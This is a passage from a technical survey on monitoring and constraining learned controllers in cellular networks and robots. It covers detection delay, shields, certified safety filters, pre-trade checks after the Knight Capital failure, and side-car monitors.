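Jäger and colleagues' robot shows a similar drawback when the margin has to cover an inaccurate model. It needed a prediction 15 control periods ahead to stay reliably within 1 m of its path. In a detailed simulation of a circular track, predicting 10 periods ahead gave largest deviations of 0.67 to 0.81 m, depending on the settings. Predicting 15 periods ahead made the monitor switch earlier and kept the largest deviations between 0.40 and 0.47 m, which left more than half of the permitted 1 m unused.

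### False alarms and detection delay

Real measurements are noisy, and noise uses up the same margin as delay. A monitor that trips at the first odd reading interrupts constantly, while one that waits for confirmation lets the fault run on. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, is a standard way to manage this tradeoff. It keeps a running total of the evidence for a fault:

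*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ), with an alarm when *C*ₜ reaches a threshold *h*.

The score *z*ₜ is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the latest reading would be under the fault than in normal operation. It is usually negative in normal operation and positive during a fault. A single high score soon fades from the total, but a run of slightly high scores adds up.

Without the floor at zero, the total would keep falling during normal operation, and after a fault it would first have to climb back to zero. *Autonomous Hamiltonian certification and changepoint detection* (2026), which applies the test to quantum devices, notes that the worst-case delay then becomes infinite. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that CUSUM with the floor has a worst-case delay close to the smallest any test can achieve at the same false-alarm rate, provided that false alarms are rare.

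Two results make the delay easy to estimate. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which uses CUSUM to decide when a language model can stop reasoning, gives both. Setting *h* = ln *γ* guarantees an average of at least *γ* readings between false alarms. The delay is inversely proportional to the average evidence per reading during the fault, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*, and measure in nats. Together they give

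delay in readings ≈ ln *γ* / *D*.

Suppose a monitor takes 100 readings a second and its operator accepts one false alarm a day. Then *γ* is 8.64 million and ln *γ* is about 16. If each reading during a fault carries 0.5 nats, the alarm takes about 32 readings, or 0.32 s. With Gaussian noise, a fault that shifts the readings by one standard deviation gives 0.5 nats per reading.

| Fault shifts readings by | One false alarm per | Approximate delay |
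|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | hour | 0.26 s |
| 1 standard deviation | day | 0.32 s |
| 1 standard deviation | year | 0.44 s |
| Half a standard deviation | day | 1.28 s |

Going from one false alarm a day to one a year adds only 0.12 s to the detection delay, while a fault half as large takes four times as long to detect. An operator with a slow monitor should therefore look for a more informative signal before accepting more false alarms. The queue example allows three readings. At one false alarm a day, each reading would have to provide about 5.3 nats of evidence, which means a jump of more than three standard deviations. A sudden flood of traffic might well cause a jump that large, but a slow drift would not.

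The formula assumes independent readings and a known fault. But network measurements taken 10 ms apart tend to be similar, so an ordinary busy spell can raise the total just as a fault does. The estimate is useful for ruling out designs, but the threshold should come from replaying long recordings of normal operation.

### CUSUM on a robot

*CUSP* (Kang and Seo, 2026) is a hazard alarm for a wheeled off-road robot that sets its threshold from normal operation. It is a side-car because it leaves the navigation model's commands unchanged. Twice a second, a small neural network uses the camera image and planned path to score the risk that driving on will become unsafe within the next four seconds. CUSP compares the score with its usual range at that site, subtracts a fixed allowance and adds the result to a running total (CUSUM). About 97% of normal frames fall below the allowance, so they add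 nothing. CUSP sets the threshold for the total from the first two minutes of driving at each site, with a target of at most ten false alarms an hour.

The team tested CUSP at five new sites with 142 hazards, each of which had made a human take over. People who watched the recordings marked the moment when continuing became unsafe. CUSP raised an alarm between that moment and the takeover for 85 hazards, compared with 26 for the best of nine other methods. When the team used the same risk scores but triggered the alarm from single frames instead of accumulating the scores over time, the number dropped to 53.

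The median delay among the detected hazards was 3.72 s, although the network takes 10 ms per frame. Nearly all the delay comes from waiting for evidence, so a faster processor would barely help. In 64 cases the alarm came more than two seconds before the human took over, which may be enough time to stop a slow robot. But CUSP would be hard to justify as the robot's only protection, because it missed 57 hazards, and at the three sites where a person drove the robot by remote control, allowing more false alarms did not raise detection beyond about 60%.

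A delay figure can also look better than it is if it leaves out the faults the detector missed. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) uses CUSUM to find where a language model's answer starts to contain unsupported claims. Its best detector raised the alarm after an average of 9 to 13 tokens (short pieces of text), depending on the false-alarm budget, but that average covers only the 19 to 32% of cases it caught.

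Accumulating a signal over time does not help if the signal carries no evidence of a fault. *How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026) tested which features of a robot's movements predict failure, using a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The frequency with which joints reversed direction scored 0.79 to 0.93 across three types of robot policy. Checking for speed-limit violations, which Gupta describes as the most common safety check in this kind of software, scored 0.41 to 0.69.

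### Finding the last recoverable moment

A detection delay means little unless it is compared with a reaction window, which many evaluations never measure. For example, *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) presents a robot monitor that takes about 2 ms per call and raises an early alarm in 48% of failing runs on one set of tasks. "Early" means before the shortest successful run would have finished, which the paper distinguishes from early enough to recover.

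Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured the window directly in *RESCUE*. They ran simulated robot arms and saved the complete state every 8 or 10 steps. When a run failed, they restarted it several times from each saved state, either letting the policy continue or first running a short recovery script that could release the object and pull the arm back. The window ended at the last state with an estimated success rate of at least 50%.

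One policy failed in 66 runs. If the policy continued, only 14 of these runs had a recoverable state, and the median window closed at step 44 of 220. With the script also available, 34 runs had a recoverable state, and the median window closed at step 64. A better fallback can therefore lengthen the reaction window without any change to the detector, but a poorly matched one can shorten it. For another policy, the median window closed at step 90 with continuation and step 70 with the script.

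One of the monitors tested, which counts the steps since the arm last moved appreciably, raised its alarms at step 133 on average. This was late, but alarms at random times also came too late in about 73% of the recoverable failures. The windows were so short that late alarms are weaker evidence against the monitor than they first appear.

Acting on false alarms also wasted time. If every alarm stops the robot and restarts the task, even a detector that flags every failure immediately saves time overall only if it interrupts no more than 2.0 to 3.3% of good runs. On the first policy, the limit for the step-counting monitor was 1.01%, but it interrupted 7.25%. These limits are specific to the experiment, in which every failure was a timeout that did no harm beyond the lost time. Where a failure breaks equipment or injures someone, many more false alarms would be worth accepting.

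The same method would work on a network testbed. An engineer can inject a fault under the heaviest realistic load, let it run for 10 ms, switch to the fallback and record whether harm follows, then repeat with 20 ms, 30 ms and so on. Testing every delay is worthwhile, even after one fails. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues re-examined 20 failed runs with more restarts, the script's chances of success rose and fell over time in 8 of them, so a later switch sometimes worked where an earlier one had not.

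### Intervening at the last moment

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) shows what a fast reaction makes possible. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it started a recovery now, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. When the predicted path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up.

The system is designed to intervene only at almost the last moment. Fighter pilots often fly low and dive steeply on purpose, so a system that took the controls during normal manoeuvres would be dangerous, and pilots would soon switch it off. The designers therefore ranked not interfering with the pilot above preventing collisions. In the terms used above, they put the edge of the trigger set very close to the edge of the recoverable set.

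Hobbs and colleagues recount that in May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than 10 seconds. The instructor, in another aircraft, radioed the student three times to recover. Around the time of the third call, Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

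The aircraft was losing more than 900 feet a second on average, so it would have dropped over 450 feet further if the recovery had started half a second later. Auto GCAS can act this late because it reacts quickly and its engineers know the recovery manoeuvre well. A network monitor that receives one report a second cannot wait as long. It has to either switch early, which causes extra interruptions, or get more frequent reports.

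### Actions that cannot be undone

The calculation so far has assumed that a fallback can still correct the problem. Some actions have no such fallback, so engineers should sort the learned controller's possible actions by whether their consequences are reversible and how soon harm follows.

| | Harm builds up slowly | Harm is immediate |
|---|---|---|
| **Reversible** | Changing a service's share of radio capacity: a side-car can suffice | Handing a phone to an overloaded cell: a side-car can shorten the disruption but not prevent it |
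| **Irreversible** | Deleting data after a waiting period: a side-car can suffice if it cancels in time | Sending a payment or a confidential email: only an inline check can prevent it |

Reversing a command does not always reverse its consequences, and the consequences matter more. A controller can switch a cell back on, but that does not restore an emergency call that the shutdown cut off. Similarly, a trading system can cancel an order only until it is filled.

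In the bottom right cell of the table, the reaction window is effectively zero, so better detection cannot help. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), a study of monitors for AI agents, states that an intervention can prevent an operation only if it succeeds while the system is still holding the operation back. A side-car cannot meet this requirement, and neither can an inline check if the software carries on after the check rejects the operation.

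Engineers can sometimes move an action to a safer cell. A waiting period before deletion gives a side-car time to cancel it. Limiting how fast a controller may change a setting also delays harm. If the excess traffic in the queue example could never exceed 50 MB/s, the time to overflow would double to 160 ms. Both measures also slow the system's response to good commands. If an action is irreversible and its harm immediate, and no adequate inline check fits the latency budget, the learned controller should not have permission to take it.

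## Inline safeguards: checking or correcting each action before it takes effect

When a side-car would act too late, an inline safeguard has to hold each command until it passes a check. Engineers often call this kind of safeguard a gate. Suppose an xApp sends a command to raise a video service's share of a cell's radio capacity from 40% to 70%, but the operator has set a limit of 60%. The gate can respond in four ways.

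| Outcome | What happens to the request for 70% | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The share becomes 70% | If the gate has missed a fault, the fault takes effect |
| Modify | The share becomes 60% | The result may not fit the rest of the model's plan |
| Delay | The share stays at 40% until a slower check finishes | The request may be out of date by then |
| Reject | The share stays at 40% | The old setting may be harmful too |

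A delay gives the gate time to run the change on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network. Belter and Głąbowski point out that a twin predicts an action's probable effects but doesn't determine whether the action should be allowed. The gate still needs a rule for making that decision from the prediction.

Rejecting a command can also do harm, as withholding a handover can, so the gate should check the consequences of leaving the share at 40% just as it checks the consequences of any other command.

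With rollback, the base station applies the 70% share first and returns to 40% later. In the meantime, other services lose packets, and a second xApp may respond by moving users to a neighbouring cell. Restoring the old share doesn't bring those users back. The old share may also no longer be suitable if traffic has changed.

### Which rules a gate can enforce

In computer security, one kind of gate is a monitor that watches a program step by step and stops it when it is about to break a rule. Schneider (2000) proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. These are rules for which every violation happens at a definite step and nothing the program does afterward can repair it.

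His example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in "no file read", where it allows every operation, and moves to "file read" when the program reads a file. From then on, it stops the program if the program tries to send a message.

A firm limit on handovers, which the reward function of Lacava and colleagues lacks, is a rule of the same kind. If no phone may change cells twice within two seconds, a gate can store the time of each phone's last handover and reject any command that would move the phone again too soon.

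A gate cannot enforce a maximum waiting time in seconds. Such a limit is also a safety property, since it is violated at a definite moment, but Schneider notes that stopping a program doesn't stop the clock. A monitor could enforce a limit measured in program steps, because halting the program would stop the count. In a cellular network, an operator might want every phone with a failing signal to get a new cell within 200 ms. If the xApp proposes nothing, the gate has nothing to reject, and the 200 ms pass anyway. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, builds this limitation into the theory by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

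A more capable gate could send the handover command itself. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) compares four kinds of monitor under two requirements: the output must always obey the rule, and a program that already obeys the rule must keep its meaning. Truncation automata can only stop the program. Suppression automata can also drop single actions, insertion automata can add actions, and edit automata can do all of these.

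All four kinds of monitor can enforce only safety properties if they must pass on each valid action before looking at the next, at least when the program may attempt any sequence of actions. An edit automaton that may hold actions back can enforce any property of finite sequences, because it can keep the actions until the whole sequence obeys the rule and then release them.

For example, suppose an energy-saving xApp is allowed to switch off a cell only if it also raises the power of a neighbouring cell to cover the gap, and it sends the switch-off command first. A gate that must accept or reject each command immediately could either accept a switch-off that no power increase follows or reject the first half of a valid pair. An edit automaton holds the first command until the second arrives and then sends both.

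Waiting a few seconds does little harm when the goal is to save energy, but a handover usually can't wait, so most of the edit automaton's extra power is unavailable there. Ligatti and colleagues say that the stricter definition is often the right one when a delay changes what an application does. They also list real-time systems among the cases where a monitor may fail because it can't finish its computation in time.

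All these results assume that the monitor sees every relevant action. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and that the rule has to cover them all. On the E2 interface, a gate that inspects only Control messages would miss the standing rules that arrive in Policy messages.

A controlled system, such as a car or a queue, keeps changing after the gate rejects a command, so the gate has to make sure that a safe action will still be available in the next cycle. Stopping an ordinary program, by contrast, ends its actions, which is enough to enforce many safety properties, though not time limits.

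### Shields

A shield is a gate that accounts for this in advance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains the idea with a 100-litre hot water tank. A learned controller opens and closes the inlet valve, trying to save energy. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second while the valve is open, and flows out at 0 to 1 litres a second. The tank must not overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

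The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because an opened valve must stay open for three seconds. At the highest inflow, that adds 6 litres and would bring a tank at 93 litres to 99. A gate that looked only one second ahead would let the controller open the valve at 97 litres, because the tank can gain at most 2 litres in that second, but the level could reach 103 litres before the valve could close. When the tank is nearly empty, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3 litres.

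Alshiekh and colleagues don't work out these limits by hand. They compute them before the controller runs:

1. They write the rule as an automaton, a simple machine that tracks whatever the rule depends on, such as how long the valve has held its setting. They describe the tank's possible behaviour in the same form.
2. They combine the two automata into a game. In each turn, the environment picks the next water level, within the limits of the description, and the controller picks an action. For the tank, the game has 602 states.
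3. They find the winning region, which contains the states from which the controller can avoid every violation whatever the environment does.
4. The shield allows an action only if it is certain to lead to another state in the winning region.

The winning region plays the same role as the recoverable set in a Simplex architecture, but it can be larger. It includes every state from which some safe strategy exists, while the recoverable set depends on a particular fallback controller.

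The description of the environment can be rough. It can leave out how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, which the controller has to learn. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only if some environment that fits the description could then lead to a violation of the rule. A vaguer description therefore leads to more blocked actions, and a wrong one removes the guarantee. If a faulty valve let in 5 litres a second, the shield would still allow the controller to open it at 93 litres, and the tank could overflow.

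### Before or after the model chooses

Alshiekh and colleagues put the shield either before or after the model. A preemptive shield gives the model a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield replaces the model's chosen action only if it is unsafe.

The post-posed shield works with a finished model without changing it. The model can also supply a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one. This would suit a handover xApp that scores all the neighbouring cells. If the best cell is full, the shield can send the phone to the second-best one instead of leaving it on a failing connection.

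The preemptive shield can save time if the model scores every action. The shield can compute which actions are safe while the model is running, then remove the unsafe ones. The loop waits only for the slower of the two computations, whereas a post-posed check would usually add its own time to the model's.

*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) compared agents that trained with a shield against agents that received one only after training. The shield can reduce performance more in the second group, because those agents may have learned a strategy that conflicts with it. For instance, a controller that learned to save energy by letting the tank run almost empty would keep being corrected in ways it never trained for. Alshiekh and colleagues add that a post-posed shield has to stay on after training, even if the agent was penalized for every unsafe choice, because the final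 model isn't guaranteed to avoid them.

*Follow the STARs* (2025) points out that engineers who build the rule into training have to repeat that work whenever the rule or the environment changes. If they use a shield instead, they only have to replace the shield.

### Moving a command to the nearest safe one

A shield can search a short list of actions, but many commands are numbers, such as a power level or a share of capacity. For these, engineers use safety filters. A safety filter executes the safe command closest to the one the controller proposed:

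*u* = the command in the safe set that minimises ‖*u* − *ũ*‖²,

where *ũ* is the proposed command and *u* the executed one. If the proposal is already safe, it passes unchanged. Otherwise the filter moves it to the nearest point on the edge of the safe set, which mathematicians call a projection. With one number and one upper limit, this is the same as cutting 70% to 60%.

In *Certified Closed-Loop Control for Packet Networks*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) designed such a filter, which they call a certified operator, for a network device that divides a link among several queues. In every control cycle, or tick, a controller proposes how much data to send from each queue and how much to drop. The controller may be a learned model, a simple rule or even an attacker's program, because the guarantee covers only the command that leaves the operator.

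The main constraint keeps each queue below a cap:

*q* + *Ā* − *s* ≤ *Q*ₘₐₓ,

where *q* is the amount of data waiting, *Ā* the most that can arrive during the tick, *s* the amount the device removes and *Q*ₘₐₓ the cap. Rearranging it gives the least that the device must remove:

*s* ≥ *q* + *Ā* − *Q*ₘₐₓ.

The total sent in each tick must also stay within the link's capacity. The following example uses invented numbers for one tick, with a link that can send 100 kB per tick and a device that is not dropping anything.

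| | Voice | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting now | 80 kB | 60 kB |
| Most that can arrive | 40 kB | 50 kB |
| Cap | 100 kB | 300 kB |
| Least the device must send | 20 kB | 0 kB |
| Model proposes | 10 kB | 90 kB |
| Operator executes | 20 kB | 80 kB |

The model's proposal could leave 80 + 40 − 10 = 110 kB in the voice queue, which is over the cap. The operator raises the voice share to the minimum of 20 kB and takes the difference from downloads, which have plenty of room.

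Enforcing the constraints one at a time would not have worked. A simple gate might raise voice to 20 kB, bringing the total to 110 kB, and then scale both amounts down to fit the link. That would leave voice with 18.2 kB, below its minimum again. Gates that correct commands can undo each other's corrections, so it is safer to enforce all the constraints in a single projection. Gates that only block commands are easier to combine, because a command that passes all of them satisfies all their rules.

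Bilal and colleagues also let an operator reserve a minimum share for protected traffic or limit a suspicious flow. Another rule requires the device to remove more traffic than the maximum that can arrive once a queue passes a warning level, so the queue is sure to shrink.

### Late readings and late commands

The example assumed that the reading is current and the command takes effect immediately. In real networks both are delayed, and the operator corrects for these delays by assuming the worst case.

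Suppose the queue reading of 80 kB is two ticks old. In each of those ticks, up to 40 kB may have arrived and, according to the operator's records, 35 kB left. The queue could now hold up to 80 + 80 − 70 = 90 kB. The full formula also adds a small allowance for counting errors, which is zero here.

Suppose the new command also takes effect one tick late. During that tick, an earlier command will remove 35 kB and another 40 kB may arrive, so the queue could hold 90 + 40 − 35 = 95 kB when the new command takes effect.

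| Situation | Voice queue could hold | Least to send | Executed (voice / downloads) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current reading, immediate effect | 80 kB | 20 kB | 20 / 80 kB |
| Reading two ticks old | 90 kB | 30 kB | 30 / 70 kB |
| Old reading, and effect one tick late | 95 kB | 35 kB | 35 / 65 kB |

The delays make the operator depart further from the model's proposal, even though the traffic may be exactly the same. If the warning level were 90 kB and the required surplus 5 kB, both delayed cases would also trigger the shrinking rule, and the minimum would jump to 45 kB. Faster measurements therefore make an inline safeguard less intrusive, much as they let a side-car trip later.

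The device may also not deliver the amount the operator requests, because it sends whole packets and shares hardware with other traffic. If it reliably delivers at least 80% of the requested amount, the operator has to request about 44 kB to be sure of 35 kB. Bilal and colleagues suggest estimating this percentage from the worst 1% of logged ticks and then subtracting a margin.

### What the operator reports

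Each command leaves with a status flag:

- CERTIFIED means that the command satisfies every constraint.
- INFEASIBLE means that no command does, so the operator has executed the best compromise it could find.
- MISSING_ENVELOPE means that the operator has no limit on how much data may arrive.
- MISSING_STATEBOUND means that it has no limit on how much data is waiting.

In the last two cases, the operator keeps a safe setting or uses a fallback. A separate breach flag marks ticks in which more data arrived than the declared limit allowed.

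The flags are useful because they show when the guarantee applies. Even a certified command is safe only if the arrival limit, the queue estimate and the assumed delivery rate are all correct. The arrival limit looks like the weakest. Where no contract restricts the traffic, Bilal and colleagues set the limit from recent history, for example at the level that 99.9% of ticks stay below, plus a margin. Without the margin, arrivals in a loop running at 1,000 ticks a second would exceed the limit about once a second. The operator also learns of a breach only after the data has arrived, so this part of an inline safeguard works like a side-car monitor.

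### Experiments and running times

Bilal and colleagues compared the operator with three alternatives: executing the proposals directly, executing them while raising alarms, and clipping them with a simple rule. When readings and commands were delayed, direct execution and clipping reacted late, and queues exceeded their limits earlier and for longer. The operator reduced these violations as long as a safe command existed.

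The team then tested the operator with different controllers. It had little effect on delay or throughput when the controller was sensible, or even when it made random proposals. When the controller deliberately starved some queues, the operator greatly shortened the longest delays and restored throughput. Someone running a learned controller would want this behavior, since it interferes little with acceptable commands and still protects strongly against terrible ones.

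The running times are for a Python program with a tick of 1 ms.

| Queues | Mean | P95 | Mean share of the tick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 38.5 µs | 52.0 µs | 3.8% |
| 128 | 37.2 µs | 50.0 µs | 3.7% |
| 512 | 335.0 µs | 511.5 µs | 33.5% |

These times are short partly because the usual constraints allow a shortcut based on sorting. Unusual constraints need a general solver, which was slower. With 512 queues, one tick in twenty takes more than half a millisecond, or 50 ticks every second at this speed. An engineer would need P99.9 or higher to know whether the operator fits the latency budget, and Bilal and colleagues don't report it. Their times also exclude the model, the measurements and the device, and they did not record which processor they used.

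All the experiments ran in a simulator that moves bytes between queues. It has no real packets, network cards or Linux scheduler, so it can't show how reliably a real device delivers what the operator requests. The results support the design of the gate, but its guarantee has not been tested on real equipment.

### What false alarms cost

A controller that makes 100 decisions a second makes 8.64 million a day. If a gate wrongly blocks 0.01% of good commands, it blocks about 864 of them every day. If the model also issues 10 harmful commands a day and the gate stops them all, only about one block in 87 is justified.

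The effect of 864 wrong blocks depends on when they happen. If they are evenly spread, they come 100 seconds apart, and the controller can try again 10 ms after each one, so users probably wouldn't notice. If they all come in a row, the gate accepts no command for 8.64 seconds, during which a phone in a car moving at 30 m/s would travel about 260 m. Clusters are likely, because a command that looks suspicious now will often look suspicious again 10 ms later. A test report should therefore give the longest run of wrong blocks as well as the rate.

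A poor test can also seem to establish a low false-alarm rate. By the 3/*n* rule, 30,000 good decisions without a false alarm are enough to show a rate below 0.01% with 95% confidence. At 100 decisions a second, this takes five minutes, but a test run in a quiet period provides very little evidence about the rate during the evening rush.

Correcting a command usually does less harm than blocking it. Suppose the request for a 70% share was harmless and the operator's 60% limit was too strict. Rejecting the request leaves the service with 40%, which is 30 percentage points below the requested share, while cutting it to 60% leaves the service only 10 points short.

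*Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics* (Chen and Nan, 2026) tested a gate that uses a learned critic to estimate how likely each action is to cause a collision. The gate accepts low-risk actions, slightly corrects moderately risky ones and hands control to a recovery program when the risk is high.

| Task | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm reaching past an obstacle: runs with a collision | 70% | 0% |
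| Same task: successful runs | 100% | 100% |
| Moving an object over a wall: runs without a collision | 9 of 150 | 130 of 150 |
| Same task: successful runs | 90.0% | 95.3% |
| Large maze: runs with a collision | 65.3% | 41.3% |

In the wall task, the gate even improved the success rate. In the maze, however, the robot still collided in two runs out of five, which shows that a learned critic can miss dangers. Such a critic lacks the guarantee of a shield or a certified operator, but it works where nobody can write down the safe set.

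Some commands have no milder version. A phone can't move halfway to another cell, and paying half an invoice would be another error. The gate can reject such commands or offer the next-best safe option. Corrections can also hide a failing model, because the network looks healthy while the gate repairs every command. Bilal and colleagues record how far the operator moves each proposal, and a steady rise in this distance would be a good reason to examine the model.

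### When no safe action is left

Sometimes every available command breaks a constraint. Suppose that after a burst of traffic, the device must send at least 70 kB of voice and 50 kB of downloads in one tick to keep both queues below their caps, but the link can carry only 100 kB. The device could drop the remaining 20 kB, but the configuration may forbid it.

The certified operator then reports INFEASIBLE and solves an easier problem. It allows each queue to miss its minimum, and looks for the command that minimises

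(distance from the proposal)² + α × (total shortfall),

where α sets how heavily the shortfall counts. This always produces a command, and it tells the operator's staff how far the system is from safety.

A weakness of the formula is that it lets the model's proposal decide which queue suffers in a shortage. The total shortfall is 20 kB for any split between 50 kB of voice with 50 kB of downloads and 70 kB of voice with 30 kB of downloads, so the device picks the split closest to the proposal. If the model has again proposed 10 kB for voice and 90 kB for downloads, the closest split is 50 kB each, and voice bears the whole shortfall. An untrusted model therefore has the most influence when the link can't meet both queues' needs. Penalizing voice shortfalls more heavily would fix this, but someone has to choose the priorities before the emergency.

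A shield avoids such dead ends if the system starts in the winning region and the description of the environment is correct. Both conditions may fail after a hardware fault or an unexpected surge. The gate then needs a prepared response, such as dropping low-priority traffic or switching to a fallback controller as in a Simplex architecture.

### Pre-trade checks and Knight Capital

Stock trading firms have used inline checks for years. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital, which was missing such a check, lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its order router. The router used no learned model, but it acted much too fast for people to supervise. The following account comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order setting out its findings, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

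The router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight was replacing an unused function with new code, and reused the flag that had once activated that function. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. When orders with the flag reached that server, they started the old function.

This function had originally stopped once it filled the customer's order. In 2005, however, Knight had moved the code that counted the filled shares and had not retested the function. It now sent orders without stopping. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight lost about $170,000 for each second the fault ran.

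Most of Knight's inline checks ran before the router, where the orders were still correct. The SEC found no adequate control on the router's output, such as a comparison between the orders entering the router and those leaving it. An inline check has to come after the last component that can corrupt a command. In this case, a counter would have been enough if it blocked further orders once the shares bought and on order for a customer reached the number requested.

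Knight's main risk monitor was a side-car. It showed positions after trades had happened, relied on people to watch it, raised no automatic alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw an unusual position growing in one account as the market opened. That account had a $2 million limit, but nothing connected the limit to the router. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, an average of $2.5 million a second. At that pace, an automatic stop at the limit would have tripped within the first second.

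The US already had a rule against this. The market access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires brokers to have controls that reject orders before they reach the market if they exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an unreasonable price or size, or appear to be duplicates. It also requires that surveillance staff receive immediate reports of completed trades, so brokers need a side-car monitor as well as an inline check. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of the financial checks. A network operator could sensibly apply the same principle by not relying on limits that a vendor builds into its own xApp.

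Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) announced as its first enforcement action under the rule. The *Market Access Rule* guidance from FINRA, the US brokerage regulator, lists firms that still exempt certain types of order from their price checks and firms that set unreasonable limits. An exempted order skips the price check, like an E2 Policy message that bypasses the gate.

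The rule sets no time limit for the checks, but trading firms have strong reasons to make them fast because they compete on speed. Vendors of specialised hardware advertise pre-trade checks that take less than a microsecond. These are sales figures, so a firm would have to measure the slowest cases on its own order flow. The speed is plausible for simple rules, since comparing an order with a stored limit takes only a few steps. O'Shea and colleagues measured a median of 0.27 µs for a direct call that included a limit check inside a base station. Simulating the order's effect on the market would take far longer, and most pre-trade checks don't attempt it.

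## Side-car safeguards: watching a copy and acting afterwards

Simulating the effect of every command takes too long for most inline checks. A side-car safeguard has time to do this, as long as it still responds within the reaction window. It can also compare thousands of cycles, or wait and measure what a command did. Its main disadvantages are that its alarm comes late and that it works from a copy of the data, which may be incomplete.

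### Taking a copy

An optical network tap splits the light in a cable, so the original traffic continues even if the monitor crashes. On an encrypted link, the copy is encrypted too, so the monitor needs the keys or has to read the data after decryption.

Many switches can copy traffic themselves through a feature called port mirroring, so nobody has to cut a cable. However, the copied traffic from both directions of a link has to leave through one port. If a 10 Gbit/s link carries 7 Gbit/s each way, the switch has 14 Gbit/s to send through a port that can carry only 10 Gbit/s. It discards at least 4 Gbit/s of the copy, or about 29%, normally without affecting the original traffic.

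A monitor can also run as a second xApp that subscribes to the same KPMs as the controller. The data arrives decoded and labelled, which saves a lot of work, but the base station may have averaged it. If a cell uses 100% of its radio capacity for 50 ms and 40% for the rest of a second, the average over that second is 43%, which doesn't show the overload.

Programs on the same computer can use a shared-memory ring, a fixed set of slots that the controller fills in order. After filling the last slot, the controller returns to the first and overwrites the oldest records. A ring of 4,096 slots that receives 2,000 records a second holds about two seconds of history. If the monitor pauses for three seconds, it misses about 1,900 records, but the controller keeps running without delay.

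This works only if the writer never waits for the reader. Some libraries make the writer wait when the ring is full, so a stalled monitor eventually stalls the controller. The side-car has then become an inline safeguard that the latency budget doesn't include. Suspending the monitor on a test system, as suggested earlier, exposes this mistake quickly.

### Lost, stale and misread data

Monitors tend to lose records at the worst times. A monitor that misses 1% of records on average may miss none at night and a third of them during a surge, which an attacker can cause. Numbering the records lets the monitor count the gaps, and a sudden rise in gaps should trigger a separate alarm.

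A monitor that processes every record can still fall behind. If 2,000 records arrive each second and it processes 1,900, after one minute it is working on data three seconds old. A monitor that triggers a response should usually skip to the newest records, while one that collects evidence for an investigation should keep them all.

The monitor may also interpret the copy differently from the system that receives the original. In 1998 Thomas Ptacek and Timothy Newsham showed how attackers could exploit this in network intrusion detection. In an insertion attack, the monitor accepts extra data that the receiver rejects, which disguises the pattern the monitor is looking for. In an evasion attack, the receiver accepts data that the monitor rejects. Both attacks were possible because computers differ in how they handle unusual or overlapping pieces of a message. Ptacek and Newsham fooled all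 four commercial products they tested.

Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN*, encountered an accidental version of the problem. Their base station labels its measurements with a radio identifier that changes when a phone reconnects, so a monitor with an old list could attribute one phone's traffic to another. They instead measured traffic in the core network, where a subscriber's identity stays the same, and rebuilt the list of addresses every 10 seconds.

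For commands, a monitor can avoid most such disagreements by reading the values the base station has decoded instead of decoding the messages itself.

### Responding after the command has gone out

A side-car can limit the damage in several ways. The times below come from earlier examples where possible, and the others are rough estimates.

| Response | What it leaves in place | Time to take effect |
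|---|---|---|
| Revoke the xApp's right to send commands | Settings and standing rules already on the base station | A few milliseconds if the RIC checks rights on every command |
| Block the source of harmful traffic | Effects of traffic already delivered | Microseconds to milliseconds at a switch, longer through the RIC |
| Switch to the fallback controller | The state that the learned controller caused | 15 ms in the queue example |
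| Roll back a setting | Side effects, such as users who have moved to another cell | About 5 to 7 ms for an acknowledgement, or a median of 265 ms where the base station has to reload its quotas |
| Alert a person | Everything, until the person acts | Minutes |

If the side-car restores an old setting without first stopping the xApp, the xApp may change it again. *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks* (Wadud, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 106 papers, describes this cycle. When an application's change is no longer in effect, the application does not measure the expected improvement, so it requests the change again. One system in the survey, by Kurtulan and colleagues, therefore blocks a rejected request for five seconds.

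Revoking an xApp's rights or stopping it does not necessarily delete the standing rules it sent in E2 Policy messages, so the response should include a list of everything the xApp has installed.

Blocking works best when the monitor can identify the source precisely. *Performance Analysis of an AI-Based IDS xApp for Cyberattack Anomaly Detection* (Yu and Kim, 2026) describes an earlier xApp called SliceX, which moves phones that flood the network into a slice (a separate share of the cell's capacity) with no resources. During an attack, SliceX cut the longest delay from over 7 seconds to about 2.3 seconds, which is still too long for a usable phone call.

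### Patterns that take many cycles to appear

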